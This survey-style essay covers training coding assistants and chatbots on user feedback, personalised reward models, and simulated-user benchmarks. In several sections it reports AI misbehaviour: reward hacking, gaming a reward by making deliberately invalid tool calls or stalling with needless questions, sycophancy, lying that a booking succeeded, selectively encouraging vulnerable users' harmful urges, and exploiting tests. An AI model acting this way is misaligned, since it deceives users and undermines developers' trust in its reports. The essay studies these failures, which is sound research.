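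The average on the right side covers the current model's actions, so the method needs fresh data after every update. Suppose the model used to suggest unittest code in pytest projects and has just learned not to. The old log contains many rejected unittest suggestions but few reactions to what the model now suggests. Before each update, Cursor has to release the current model to users and collect their reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

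The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, which implies that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If they had previously accepted 25 out of 100, they would now accept about 25 out of 79 and reject 54 instead of 75. The model improved mainly by interrupting users less, which many developers would welcome. But the simplified reward would count a suggestion as a success even if the user deleted it a minute after accepting it.

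### From acceptance to retained code

GitHub originally optimised Copilot's completions for acceptance rate. Like Mozannar and colleagues, it found that this could favour short, simple suggestions, so it began to optimise for accepted and retained characters as well.

GitHub's reinforcement learning also rewards completions for being valid code in the project's style, staying relevant to the task and saving manual effort. An early version of this training produced long completions with too many comments. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted. GitHub then limited comments and penalized unnecessary ones. That probably suits most programmers, but some like heavily commented code.

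Copilot also has a feature called next edit suggestions, which proposes changes to existing code. The reward used to train it comes from a large reasoning model that grades each edit against written criteria. GitHub uses developers' reactions later, to choose which version to release. It runs A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the current one. The first three columns of figures are GitHub's, and the last is the product of the first two, which estimates the change in the number of accepted suggestions.

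| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions hidden by users | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | about +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | about 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | about −4% |

The November release had the largest increase in acceptance rate, but users seem to have accepted slightly fewer suggestions in total. Whether that is an improvement depends on the user. Some developers told GitHub that the feature offered suggestions too readily, while others wanted them immediately and continuously. GitHub has concentrated on a default that works for most people, but is exploring a version that adjusts to each developer's reactions.

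Another way to use retained code is to train the model to produce it directly. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Echo* with a code completion tool at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Whenever the tool received a request, the system recorded the code before and after the cursor. Once the developer had moved on, it treated whatever code was now between those two sections as the right answer, and a language model shortened this to the length of one suggestion. Some examples had an empty answer, to teach the model when to suggest nothing.

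Over five months of refining this process, the acceptance rate among Tencent's developers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, whose code had not been part of the training data, the rate was 25.0% with the old model and 37.6% with the new one. At Tencent, the share of code that came from the tool rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%.

Dong and colleagues warn that the code a developer leaves behind may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick hack, rather than what the developer considers best. They also reduced the weight of edits to which the model assigned very low probability, so that it would not learn "idiosyncratic user noise". Many of these edits were probably large blocks of pasted code, but some may have reflected personal taste.

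### Training Composer while people use it

Reactions to an agent are harder to turn into a reward, because the user may respond only after dozens of actions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor does this for Composer, the model behind its coding agent. Developers usually train agents in simulated projects. A simulated computer can be very realistic, but a simulated user is much less realistic. Training on live use avoids the need for a simulated user.

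In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version of the model, converts users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights and runs standard tests on the new version. It releases the new version if the results aren't noticeably worse. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data recent. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a lot of data.

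The rewards draw on signals similar to those that Baumann and colleagues measured in *SWE-chat*, including whether the agent's edits stay in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5 in 2026, the new version produced these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
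| Delay | −10.3% |

The first two improvements are small, and Cursor gives no margins of error. But even a small change would affect a great many sessions, and Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day.

The training also rewarded two behaviours that Cursor did not want. One involved tool calls, which agents use to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer received no penalty for those examples. It learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

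Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. This behaviour was harder to spot than the first, because asking is often right when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward made Composer stop asking once the request was clear. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward.

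Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in live training because real users complain when they don't get what they need, so each hack works like a bug report. This is true only if the complaints affect the reward. A user who received a broken tool call had good reason to be unhappy, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the user's reaction had no effect on training. In both cases, Cursor's staff had to find and fix the flaw.

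### What engineers' replies can teach an agent

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen language models, examines conversational feedback in more detail. A language model labelled senior engineers' replies to a coding assistant in 125,528 sessions. Excluding the first message of each session, it classed 76.6% of replies as neutral, 20.0% as negative and 3.5% as positive. People evidently complain much more often than they praise, and usually move on to the next request when the work is good. The negative share is well below the 45.7% pushback in *SWE-chat*, partly because the model was instructed to label doubtful cases "neutral".

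The team then trained a model on these labels in three ways. Ordinary fine-tuning treated all the assistant's past responses as examples to copy. A second version gave slightly more weight to responses that users liked and slightly less to those they disliked. The third, Span-KTO, also made the disliked responses less likely. For each response *S*, it calculates how much more probable the response has become since training began:

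*r*(*S*) = log π(*S* | *x*) − log π₀(*S* | *x*)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the original. Training pushes *r*(*S*) above a running average for liked responses and below it for disliked ones. Unlike DPO, this method doesn't need two responses to the same request. Neutral responses serve as ordinary examples.

Span-KTO did best on all five coding benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, it solved 59.8% of tasks, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. On a private benchmark, it raised the score from 14.8% to 28.1%. Responses that users disliked can still contain a lot of useful code, and discarding them lowered the model's average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%.

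These gains are mostly in correctness. Mistakes in carrying out the task accounted for 56.6% of the negative replies and misunderstandings for 21.1%, and most of the benchmarks check whether a fix works. But on tasks the model failed to solve, an automatic judge's scores also rose by 34.5% for efficiency and 26.5% for communication. Feedback from many users can therefore improve how an agent works as well as what it produces, at least where users broadly agree.

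### Learning what the average user accepts

All of these systems combine every user's reactions into one reward and train one model for everybody, so they learn what the average user accepts. Suppose 70% of users would accept only a heavily commented version of a function, and the other 30% only a plain one. Under Cursor's simplified reward, the commented version earns 0.45 on average and the plain one 0.05. A model that can't tell the two groups apart will always suggest the commented version, even to the 30% who would reject it.

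*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows the same problem mathematically. If people compare the same two texts, an ordinary reward model that fits the data perfectly predicts that each person's probability of preferring the first text equals the share of people who chose it. The model therefore works like a majority vote, and its prediction gets further from what the minority wants as the majority grows.

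The model gets some information about the user from the open files. For example, it can suggest pytest in a project that already uses it, even if nothing identifies the developer. But the files don't show how often this developer wants to be interrupted, or whether they want the rest of the file left alone. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work, which would tailor the training to projects but not to individuals.

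The same limit applies to chat assistants. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference."

### Fitting a reward to one person

The rule that ordinary reward models use to predict people's choices, σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), is called the Bradley–Terry formula. To personalise it, researchers add a list of numbers *z*_u that represents the user *u*:

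*P*(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂ by *u*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁, *z*_u) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂, *z*_u))

Suppose *y*₁ is a small bug fix and *y*₂ restructures the file. For the Python developer, the personal scores might be 2 and 0, which gives an 88% probability of preferring the small fix. For a colleague who likes tidying, the scores might be 0 and 2, which gives a 12% probability of preferring the small fix. If half the users were like the developer and half like the colleague, the ordinary model would predict 50% for everyone, which is off by 38 percentage points for each user.

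The main difficulty is finding *z*_u from the small amount of feedback that one person gives. Three methods do this differently.

Li and colleagues' method, **P-RLHF**, learns a vector for each user while training the language model with a version of DPO. Each vector is the sum of a shared part, *e*₀, which represents what people have in common, and a personal offset, *o*_u. The system puts the vector in front of the prompt, as if it were a few extra words. A new user gets only *e*₀ until the system has trained on some of their feedback. A variant describes each user as a mixture of a few typical users, which requires less data per person.

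**Variational preference learning** (VPL) treats *z* as a latent variable, meaning something that affects people's choices but that nobody observes. In Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, a second network, the encoder, reads a few of the user's comparisons and estimates which values of *z* are plausible. Training maximises

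E[log *P*(user's choice | *z*)] − KL(*q*(*z* | comparisons) ‖ *p*(*z*))

The first term rewards values of *z* that predict the user's choices well. The second penalises the encoder's estimate, *q*, for moving far from *p*, the range of values expected before the user has answered anything. This makes the estimate less likely to shift too far because of a few answers. Adding a new user requires no further training, because the encoder needs only their comparisons to estimate *z*.

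The encoder also estimates its own uncertainty, so the system can choose the most informative comparisons, much as BED-LLM chooses its questions. In simulated robot tasks, this method achieved the same performance with half as many comparisons.

**FSPO** (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) puts the user's past comparisons in the prompt instead of calculating a separate vector. It trains the language model on many invented users to predict what each would choose next. The model can also write a short description of the user and then use it in its answer.

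| | P-RLHF | VPL | FSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback needed from a user | Enough to train a vector; about five conversations per person in the largest dataset | 2 to 8 comparisons | 4 or 8 comparisons in the test with reviews |
| Tested on | Summaries, instructions and conversations | Robot tasks, texts about pets and general answers | Reviews, explanations and general questions |
| Evidence from real people | Their recorded choices, but GPT-4o judged the results | None | 50 people judged the results |
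| Preferences about code | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

*Copilot Arena*'s users cast about seven votes each over three months, so a developer could realistically provide eight comparisons, though not quickly. Some tests use much more feedback. For summaries of Reddit posts, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used 100 or 150 comparisons from each person in the training data and 50 from each new user.

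### How well personal rewards work

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL with invented users who each cared about one quality. In the first test, one user valued helpfulness and the other honesty, and the researchers kept only the pairs of answers on which the two disagreed. An ordinary reward model based on GPT-2, an old language model, predicted the users' choices correctly 49.8% of the time, which is no better than guessing. VPL reached 74.8%. With four users, VPL's accuracy fell to 61.5%, compared with 53.5% for the ordinary model. These results show that the method can separate clear types of user. They don't show that it can capture an individual's taste, because real people differ in many more than four ways.

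Li and colleagues tested P-RLHF on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries. GPT-4o played each user and compared P-RLHF's responses with those of a model that had the same written information about the user but no personal vector. P-RLHF won 62% to 66% of the time, depending on the version. The comparison used only 76 responses and counted a tie as a win for both sides, which makes the advantage look larger than it was.

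The FSPO study provides the best evidence from human participants. Fifty people first chose between pairs of answers so that the model could learn their preferences. They did not write descriptions of themselves. Each then judged 11 new pairs. They preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on varied answers 72.3% of the time.

Some of this advantage may not come from personalisation. In an earlier test with simulated users, Singh and colleagues included a model trained on all users' preferences together. The table shows how often an automatic judge preferred each method's answers to the original model's.

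| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| VPL | 67.3% |
| Ordinary preference training, not personalised | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | 90.3% |
| Original model, given the user's true description | 90.9% |

Ordinary preference training beat VPL and accounted for much of FSPO's gain. The human study didn't include ordinary preference training for comparison, so it can't show how much of the 68.2% came from fitting answers to the person and how much from better answers in general. The last row suggests that an accurate description in the prompt can work as well as any of the trained methods, so users who can describe what they want may not need a personal reward.

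Two other studies also involved real people. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, give each user a weighted mixture of a few basic rewards:

*r*_u = λ₁*r*₁ + λ₂*r*₂ + … + λ_k*r*_k

The system only has to estimate the weights λ, so ten responses from the user are enough. People preferred its output to GPT-4o's default response 67% of the time. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) also reports improvements from 5 to 20 user comparisons, but for preferences about food and images.

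None of these studies tested preferences about code. The summaries in P-RLHF and the reviews in FSPO came closest to personal writing, with simulated users who differed in whether they wanted short or long texts and positive or negative ones. A programmer would also find comparisons more tiring, because choosing between two bug fixes may mean reading both, while choosing between two answers to a general question takes seconds.

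A system could learn from ordinary conversations instead of asking for comparisons. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes training that combines a user's long-term history with their reaction to each response. Predicting what a person will like is still hard. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained on human ratings of personalised responses reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with such ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Strong LLM judges did no better. Trained human raters agreed with one another only moderately, so part of the problem may be that only the user knows the right answer.

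### Pleasing users at the expense of quality

A model can also follow a personal reward too closely. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, three of ten simulated users always preferred the shorter of two summaries. After training, P-RLHF gave those users empty summaries. Li and colleagues present this as a success because an empty summary is what the reward implies, but a real person who likes short summaries would not want an empty one.

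Approval can be as misleading a signal as length. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. This tendency to say what pleases people is called sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. This is an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

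OpenAI's automatic tests gave good results, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users. The A/B tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to win approval.

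Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced more extreme versions of this behaviour in experiments for *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip but its booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the tool's output, and they gave poor ratings when the assistant reported the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

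In another setting, simulated users told the assistant about harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most gave good ratings for sensible advice, but a few gave them when the assistant encouraged the urge. Even when these few made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their urges, while behaving properly with everyone else. Average results would therefore not have revealed the problem.

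Williams and colleagues simulated all their users and accept that some of the ratings were unrealistic. Their argument requires only a small minority of real users to respond in this way. They also identify a risk of personalisation. Paid raters are usually anonymous to the model, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general, whereas a model with information about its user can learn what pleases that person, including any weaknesses.

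As with the booking assistant, users of coding agents often don't see everything the agent does. A developer who reads only the final message can't tell whether the agent ran the tests, and may reward a confident report either way. A writing assistant could earn approval by praising a weak draft. Composer's needless questions are newer evidence that training on real users' reactions can teach a commercial product bad habits, although that habit was far less serious and exploited a flaw in the reward rather than a weakness in the users.

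### Remedies and their limits

The most common remedy is to combine several rewards, so that a model can't score well by pleasing users alone. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict when users of its chatbot would give a response a "Love" reaction, which only about 0.1% of responses received. Meta combined this reward with one for helpfulness, based on expert comparisons, and one for safety. The results depend on how much weight each reward gets, and the GPT-4o update shows that adding a new reward can upset a balance that worked before.

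Automatic tests can give coding agents a second reward that doesn't depend on the user's approval. But models can exploit tests, for example by looking up the published fix for a bug. In the Qwen Team's experiments with test-based rewards, the agent solved 28.57% of tasks on three benchmarks with such exploits. Checking the training tasks and monitoring the agent's behaviour reduced this to 0.56%. Tests also can't check for user preferences that don't affect whether the code runs.

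A more precise reward may help with style. A single score for a long session doesn't identify which of the model's hundreds of actions was at fault. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a method that inserts a short hint, such as a list of available tools, at the point where the model went wrong. It then trains the model to respond without the hint as it would with it. Cursor used this for coding style and communication as well as for errors. Somebody still has to decide what counts as good style, so the added precision doesn't make the training more personal.

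Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent manipulation. Adding standard safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the setting where they tested it most closely. But it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of travelling instead, which was harder to detect.

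The Qwen Team's solution is to learn directly from large amounts of real feedback instead of using a fixed reward model, whose weaknesses a model in training will eventually find. This removes one source of error. But Williams and colleagues also trained directly on users' ratings, with the method that Span-KTO extends, and their model still learned to manipulate people because of a weakness in the ratings themselves.

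OpenAI changed how it approves releases. It committed to treating problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to giving more weight to expert testers' impressions. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let some volunteers try new versions early. OpenAI admits that its tests won't catch everything. Tests for sycophancy might also miss a model that flatters only certain people. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same before and after training on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

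## How adaptation is measured, and why the research is fragmented

To compare ways of adapting to a user, researchers have to score how well each one meets the user's preferences. Asking the user is slow, and few people will repeat a programming task for several assistants. In many recent tests, researchers therefore decide in advance what an invented user wants and have a language model play that user.

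### From a persona to a checkable requirement

PersonaCodeBench, by Wang and colleagues, pairs existing programming tasks with personas, which describe a user's role, skills, working conditions and preferences. One persona is a developer making a first contribution to a project. Scoring takes four steps:

1. **Write the requirements.** The researchers translate the persona's traits into demands that suit the task. The first-time contributor may want the agent to keep its patch separate from files the user had already changed, explain the fix through a concrete failure, and report accurately which tests it ran.
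2. **Fix the conditions.** Before any agent starts, they decide when the user will mention each requirement and what evidence will count as meeting it.
3. **Hold the conversation.** A simulated user makes the requests, but a separate control program decides what it may reveal. Often the agent has to meet one requirement before it learns of the next. If it falls short, the simulated user says what is missing.
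4. **Check the result twice.** One check covers the original programming task, and the other covers the personal requirements. The agent gets credit only if it passes both.

The 100 tasks in the main test have 186 such requirements, between one and three each.

An agent must pass both the original task's tests and the personal requirements, so it gets no credit for clearly explaining a fix that doesn't work, or for a working fix that ignores the user. Both kinds of failure occur. Of 874 graded runs that passed the original task's tests, 179 (20.5%) failed the personal requirements. When the users were designers, GPT-6 Luna met the personal requirements in four of the five cases graded on them, but none of its nine valid attempts solved the programming task.

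The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed both checks on 48% of the tasks. This figure doesn't measure how often agents disappoint users in general, because Wang and colleagues designed their screening to keep tasks that GPT-6 Luna solved in the original form but failed in the personalised one. Luna passed 19% of the tasks with the personas and 45% without them, but some of that gap comes from this screening. Disclosing requirements late explains little of the difficulty, since Luna still passed only 20% when it received them all in the first message.

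The automatic judgements also contain errors. Two software engineers reviewed 148 of them, mostly made during conversations, and agreed with an estimated 71.0%. The system accepted 74.5% of the requirements that the engineers considered met. If these errors were independent, an agent that met three requirements would have about a 41% chance (0.745³) of getting all three accepted the first time.

Agents can usually try again, but a wrong judgement can still use up the conversation. In one run with the first-time contributor, the system couldn't confirm that the agent had left the user's notes untouched, because its initial snapshot didn't identify the file's contents. The simulated user tried five times to move on, and the control program refused each time, although the final check found that the agent had kept its patch separate. The run ended before the agent had received the full task,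 and its code passed 7 of 20 hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 19 in a run that disclosed everything at the start.

### Measuring how much guidance an agent needs

Two other benchmarks measure guidance in different ways. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, count corrections. They rebuilt 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions, keeping each user's requests and the circumstances that prompted them. The simulated user stays silent unless the agent's progress calls for a comment. The score is

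user correction = number of explicit corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges

The score counts corrections and nudges, which are hints or sceptical questions. Two corrections and one nudge, for example, give 2.2. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63% of the tasks with an average score of 1.38, while MiniMax 2.7 solved 40% with an average of 2.17. Across seven models, the correlation between success rate and correction score was −0.92. Weaker agents make more mistakes, so the score largely duplicates the success rate. It would reveal more about preferences if it counted only objections to code that worked.

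The benchmark also shows that some preferences can't be judged from finished code alone. The code from the original sessions reached the pass mark on only about 78% of the tasks for which it was available. About 35% of the unmet goals concerned how the work was done, such as diagnosing a bug before editing.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task the same and changes how the user explains it. Its simulated user, modelled on the "expert nitpickers" in *SWE-chat*, starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's files and adds requirements one at a time. On 75 tasks, Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 50.7% with full instructions to 26.7% with this user, and GPT 5.5's fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. The original tasks' standards still determine success, so the drop measures how well agents collect and remember requirements. A developer's preference against unnecessary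 renaming would affect the score only if the original task covered it.

### How well simulated users match real people

The largest comparisons of simulated users with real people come from customer service. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) call simulated users unreliable stand-ins. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

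People in four countries also did 18 of the tasks. American participants succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated user had failed all five runs, and 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five. Some of the first gap is to be expected, because tasks chosen for failing five times include some that failed by chance, but that doesn't explain the second gap. The simulation's average error was 20.3 percentage points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English.

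*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 user simulators on 165 tasks. Most general-purpose models made the agent's job too easy when they simulated users. They gave more information at once and complained less than people did, and the agent's success rate rose from 63.6% with people to as much as 77.8% with simulators. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations, it overrated how natural the agent seemed and slightly underrated task success. Telling one simulator how people differ from it made some of its behaviour more realistic but lowered its overall match with people.

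The evidence on writing is more encouraging. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, collected 459 conversations in which people created documents with an assistant. When they gave a simulator a profile of each person's preferences and style, the rank correlation between its ratings of the assistants and the people's ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.70. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that training simulators also brings their ratings closer to human ratings on these data.

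However, Dou and colleagues calculated the 0.70 from averages for each combination of assistant and document type, which hides differences in individual taste. When two people used the same assistant for the same topic, they gave different ratings 78.5% of the time. The profiles also came from the conversations that the simulator was meant to reproduce, so the method needs real data about a person before it can simulate them.

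The most direct test for coding is *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026), which gave several simulators the same recorded sessions and had an LLM judge compare each simulated reply with what the user had actually written. It also replayed each session with two agents, one told to repeat the actions the user had objected to and one told to avoid them. A good simulator should make the second agent look better.

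| Simulator | Similarity to real replies (0–100) | How often the agent avoiding objectionable actions won | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Together's | 51.3 | 55.6% | Lets the agent continue where the user stepped in |
| SWE-Interact's | 35.0 | 50.6% | Asks for work the user never requested |
| SWE-WhatIf's | 53.2 | 66.3% | Asks for work the user never requested |

Only SWE-WhatIf's simulator distinguished the two agents better than chance. It works from the user's goals and the reasons behind each request, whereas SWE-Together's stays close to the recorded messages. In 96.1% of replays, SWE-Together's simulator failed at least once to object to something that had made the real user intervene. Wu and colleagues had found that four people could not reliably distinguish the SWE-Together simulator's conversations from real ones. Evidently, a simulator can sound like a user without raising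 the objections that a test of preferences depends on.

SWE-WhatIf's simulator is still far from perfect. Sixteen people who replayed their own sessions marked 49% of its replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly so and 13% as unlike them. The simulator also ignores anything the recorded session gives no evidence about, so if the agent never added comments in that session, the simulated user expresses no preference about them.

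### What imperfect simulation can still show

Some results hardly depend on whether the simulated user is realistic. If a user says "don't touch this file" and the agent changes it, a script can detect the failure even if the conversation was artificial. The evidence that agents break rules they have been given is therefore fairly reliable, at least for rules that software can check.

Comparisons between methods are less reliable, but they can hold if the difference is large and appears with several simulators. In SWE-Interact, GPT 5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 25.3% to 22.7% when Opus 4.7 played the user, but lost by 24.0% to 30.7% when GPT 5.5 played the user. The ranking of the two agents is therefore uncertain, but both did much worse than with full instructions, whichever model played the user. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulators, then repeating a smaller set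 of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds.

Absolute figures are the least reliable results from simulations. For example, CIPHER reduced editing by about a third, but that figure depends on how readily GPT-4, the simulated user, edits text. Real writers might leave many of the same texts alone. Simulation is also a poor way to measure how quickly an assistant can learn a real person's taste, because most simulated users have a fixed preference and mention it whenever the assistant violates it.

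The coding benchmarks are not independent of one another either. *SWE-chat* supplied 48 of SWE-Together's 109 tasks and the model for SWE-Interact's user, and SWE-WhatIf reuses sessions from both *SWE-chat* and SWE-Together. If the early adopters in the *SWE-chat* data are unusual, the same bias may affect all four benchmarks.

### One preference in four research communities

Even these closely related benchmarks define users differently. SWE-Interact has one persona, *SWE-Journey* (2026) has four, and UserSWE, by Wu and colleagues at Tencent, has eight that change during a conversation. Most let users act only through messages, a gap *SWE-Touch* was built to fill. The differences are larger between research communities, as the Python developer's preference for small, local changes shows.

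| Community | Usual name | Data | Metric | Usual phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Minimal edit, or scope of a change | Repositories, bug reports and instruction files | Tests, and checks on which files or lines changed | Before |
| Human–computer interaction | Control, or the agent's autonomy | People using a tool, interviews and surveys | Ratings of control, time taken, actions approved | During |
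| Language-model personalisation | User preference, or an entry in a profile | A user's past sessions or texts, often simulated | Violations, or an LLM judge's score | After one session, for use before the next |
| Reinforcement learning | Part of a reward, usually without a name | Reactions from many users | Edits kept, dissatisfied replies | After |

*SWE-IF* is an example from software engineering, *Hedwig* from human–computer interaction, *ToM-SWE* from personalisation, and Cursor's training of Composer from reinforcement learning. These fields overlap, and many researchers work in more than one, but the fields tend to measure adaptation differently.

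Suppose an agent fixes a developer's bug by changing three lines and also renames variables on 40 others. All the tests pass, but the developer undoes the renaming. A software engineering study would record a correct fix that changed too much. A study of human–computer interaction might record five wasted minutes and a lower rating for control. A personalisation benchmark would count one violated preference, and a reward based on the share of changed lines the developer kept would be 3/43, or 7%.

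If the developer is in a hurry and leaves the renaming in place, retention rises to 100%, even though the developer likes the change no better and its scope is still excessive. An agent can therefore do well on one measure and badly on another. No formula converts between the measures, so we can't tell whether TellOnce's fall in violations is a larger improvement than Cursor's 2.28% rise in retained edits. The two also differ in that TellOnce adapts to one user, while Cursor's training adapts to all users.

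### What the surveys cover

The main surveys divide the subject differently. Afzoon and colleagues divide it by phase, *Personalization of Large Language Models* by how many people a method serves, and Xu and colleagues by what an agent does.

Surveys of personalised alignment concentrate on how to change a model's output. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) separates methods that act during training from those that act while the model generates text, and adds a category for modelling the user. The split between training and generation is based on when the computation happens, so it doesn't show whether a method uses signals from before, during or after an interaction. For example, an adapter trained on old e-mails and a reward model trained on today's reactions both belong under training, although the e-mails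 were written before the interaction and the reactions came after it.

For writing, Lee, Gero and colleagues (2024) reviewed 115 papers in *A Design Space for Intelligent and Interactive Writing Assistants* because research on these assistants had become fragmented across communities. They describe assistants by task, user, technology, interaction and ecosystem, which includes the social and economic setting. Their scheme can describe who is writing and why more fully than the others, but it doesn't cover coding agents that edit a whole repository.

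The division into before, during and after helps readers notice alternatives, since researchers rarely compare instruction files, questions and edits with one another. But it doesn't show which method works best, or which the assistant should rely on when they conflict.

A shared measure of the user's effort would make it possible to compare the phases. Suppose, for illustration, that writing a rule takes five minutes, answering a question takes half a minute per task, and an assistant that learns from corrections needs two of them at four minutes each. Over four tasks, writing a rule takes five minutes, answering questions takes two, and making corrections takes eight. Over 20 tasks, answering questions takes ten minutes and the other totals stay the same. Answering questions therefore takes the least time for a preference that matters briefly, and writing a rule takes the least for one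 that lasts. A proper comparison would require measuring these times for the same people.

### An experiment with the same users

An experiment could do this with 60 professional developers working in their own repositories. For two weeks, everyone would use the same agent without personalisation while the software recorded their edits and messages. Each developer would then spend 15 minutes writing an instruction file. For the next eight weeks, the software would randomly assign each new task to one of six conditions:

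- no personal information;
- general advice pooled from other developers;
- the developer's own instruction file;
- up to three questions from the agent during the task;
- rules inferred from the developer's earlier edits and messages;
- rules inferred in the same way from another developer.

The second and sixth conditions are essential because Huang and colleagues found that pooled advice and a stranger's instructions did about as well as a developer's own. Each task would start without memories from the others, so one method couldn't benefit from another's signals. Developers would know when the agent asked questions, but the software could hide which of the other conditions they were in.

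Every condition would use the same measures:

- whether the code passes the tests;
- how many lines the agent changed outside the area the developer considers necessary;
- how many minutes the developer spent writing rules, answering questions, reviewing and correcting;
- how much of the code remains two weeks later.

For some tasks, the agent would also produce a second version under another condition, and the developer would choose between them without knowing which was which. This would reveal preferences that the line count misses.

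The study would have to be large. It would need about 385 tasks per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of results that developers accept without correction. Six conditions would require about 2,310 tasks, or 39 per developer. These figures assume that the tasks are independent, but tasks by the same developer are not fully independent, so the real number could differ.

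After the main comparison, the researchers could let the assistant update its rules and test how well each method adapts when a developer changes projects or preferences. They could also simulate each participant using data from the first two weeks and repeat the experiment with the simulated developers. If these ranked the six conditions in the same order as the real developers, later studies could rely on simulation with more confidence. A parallel study with writers could replace repositories with documents and tests with factual checks.
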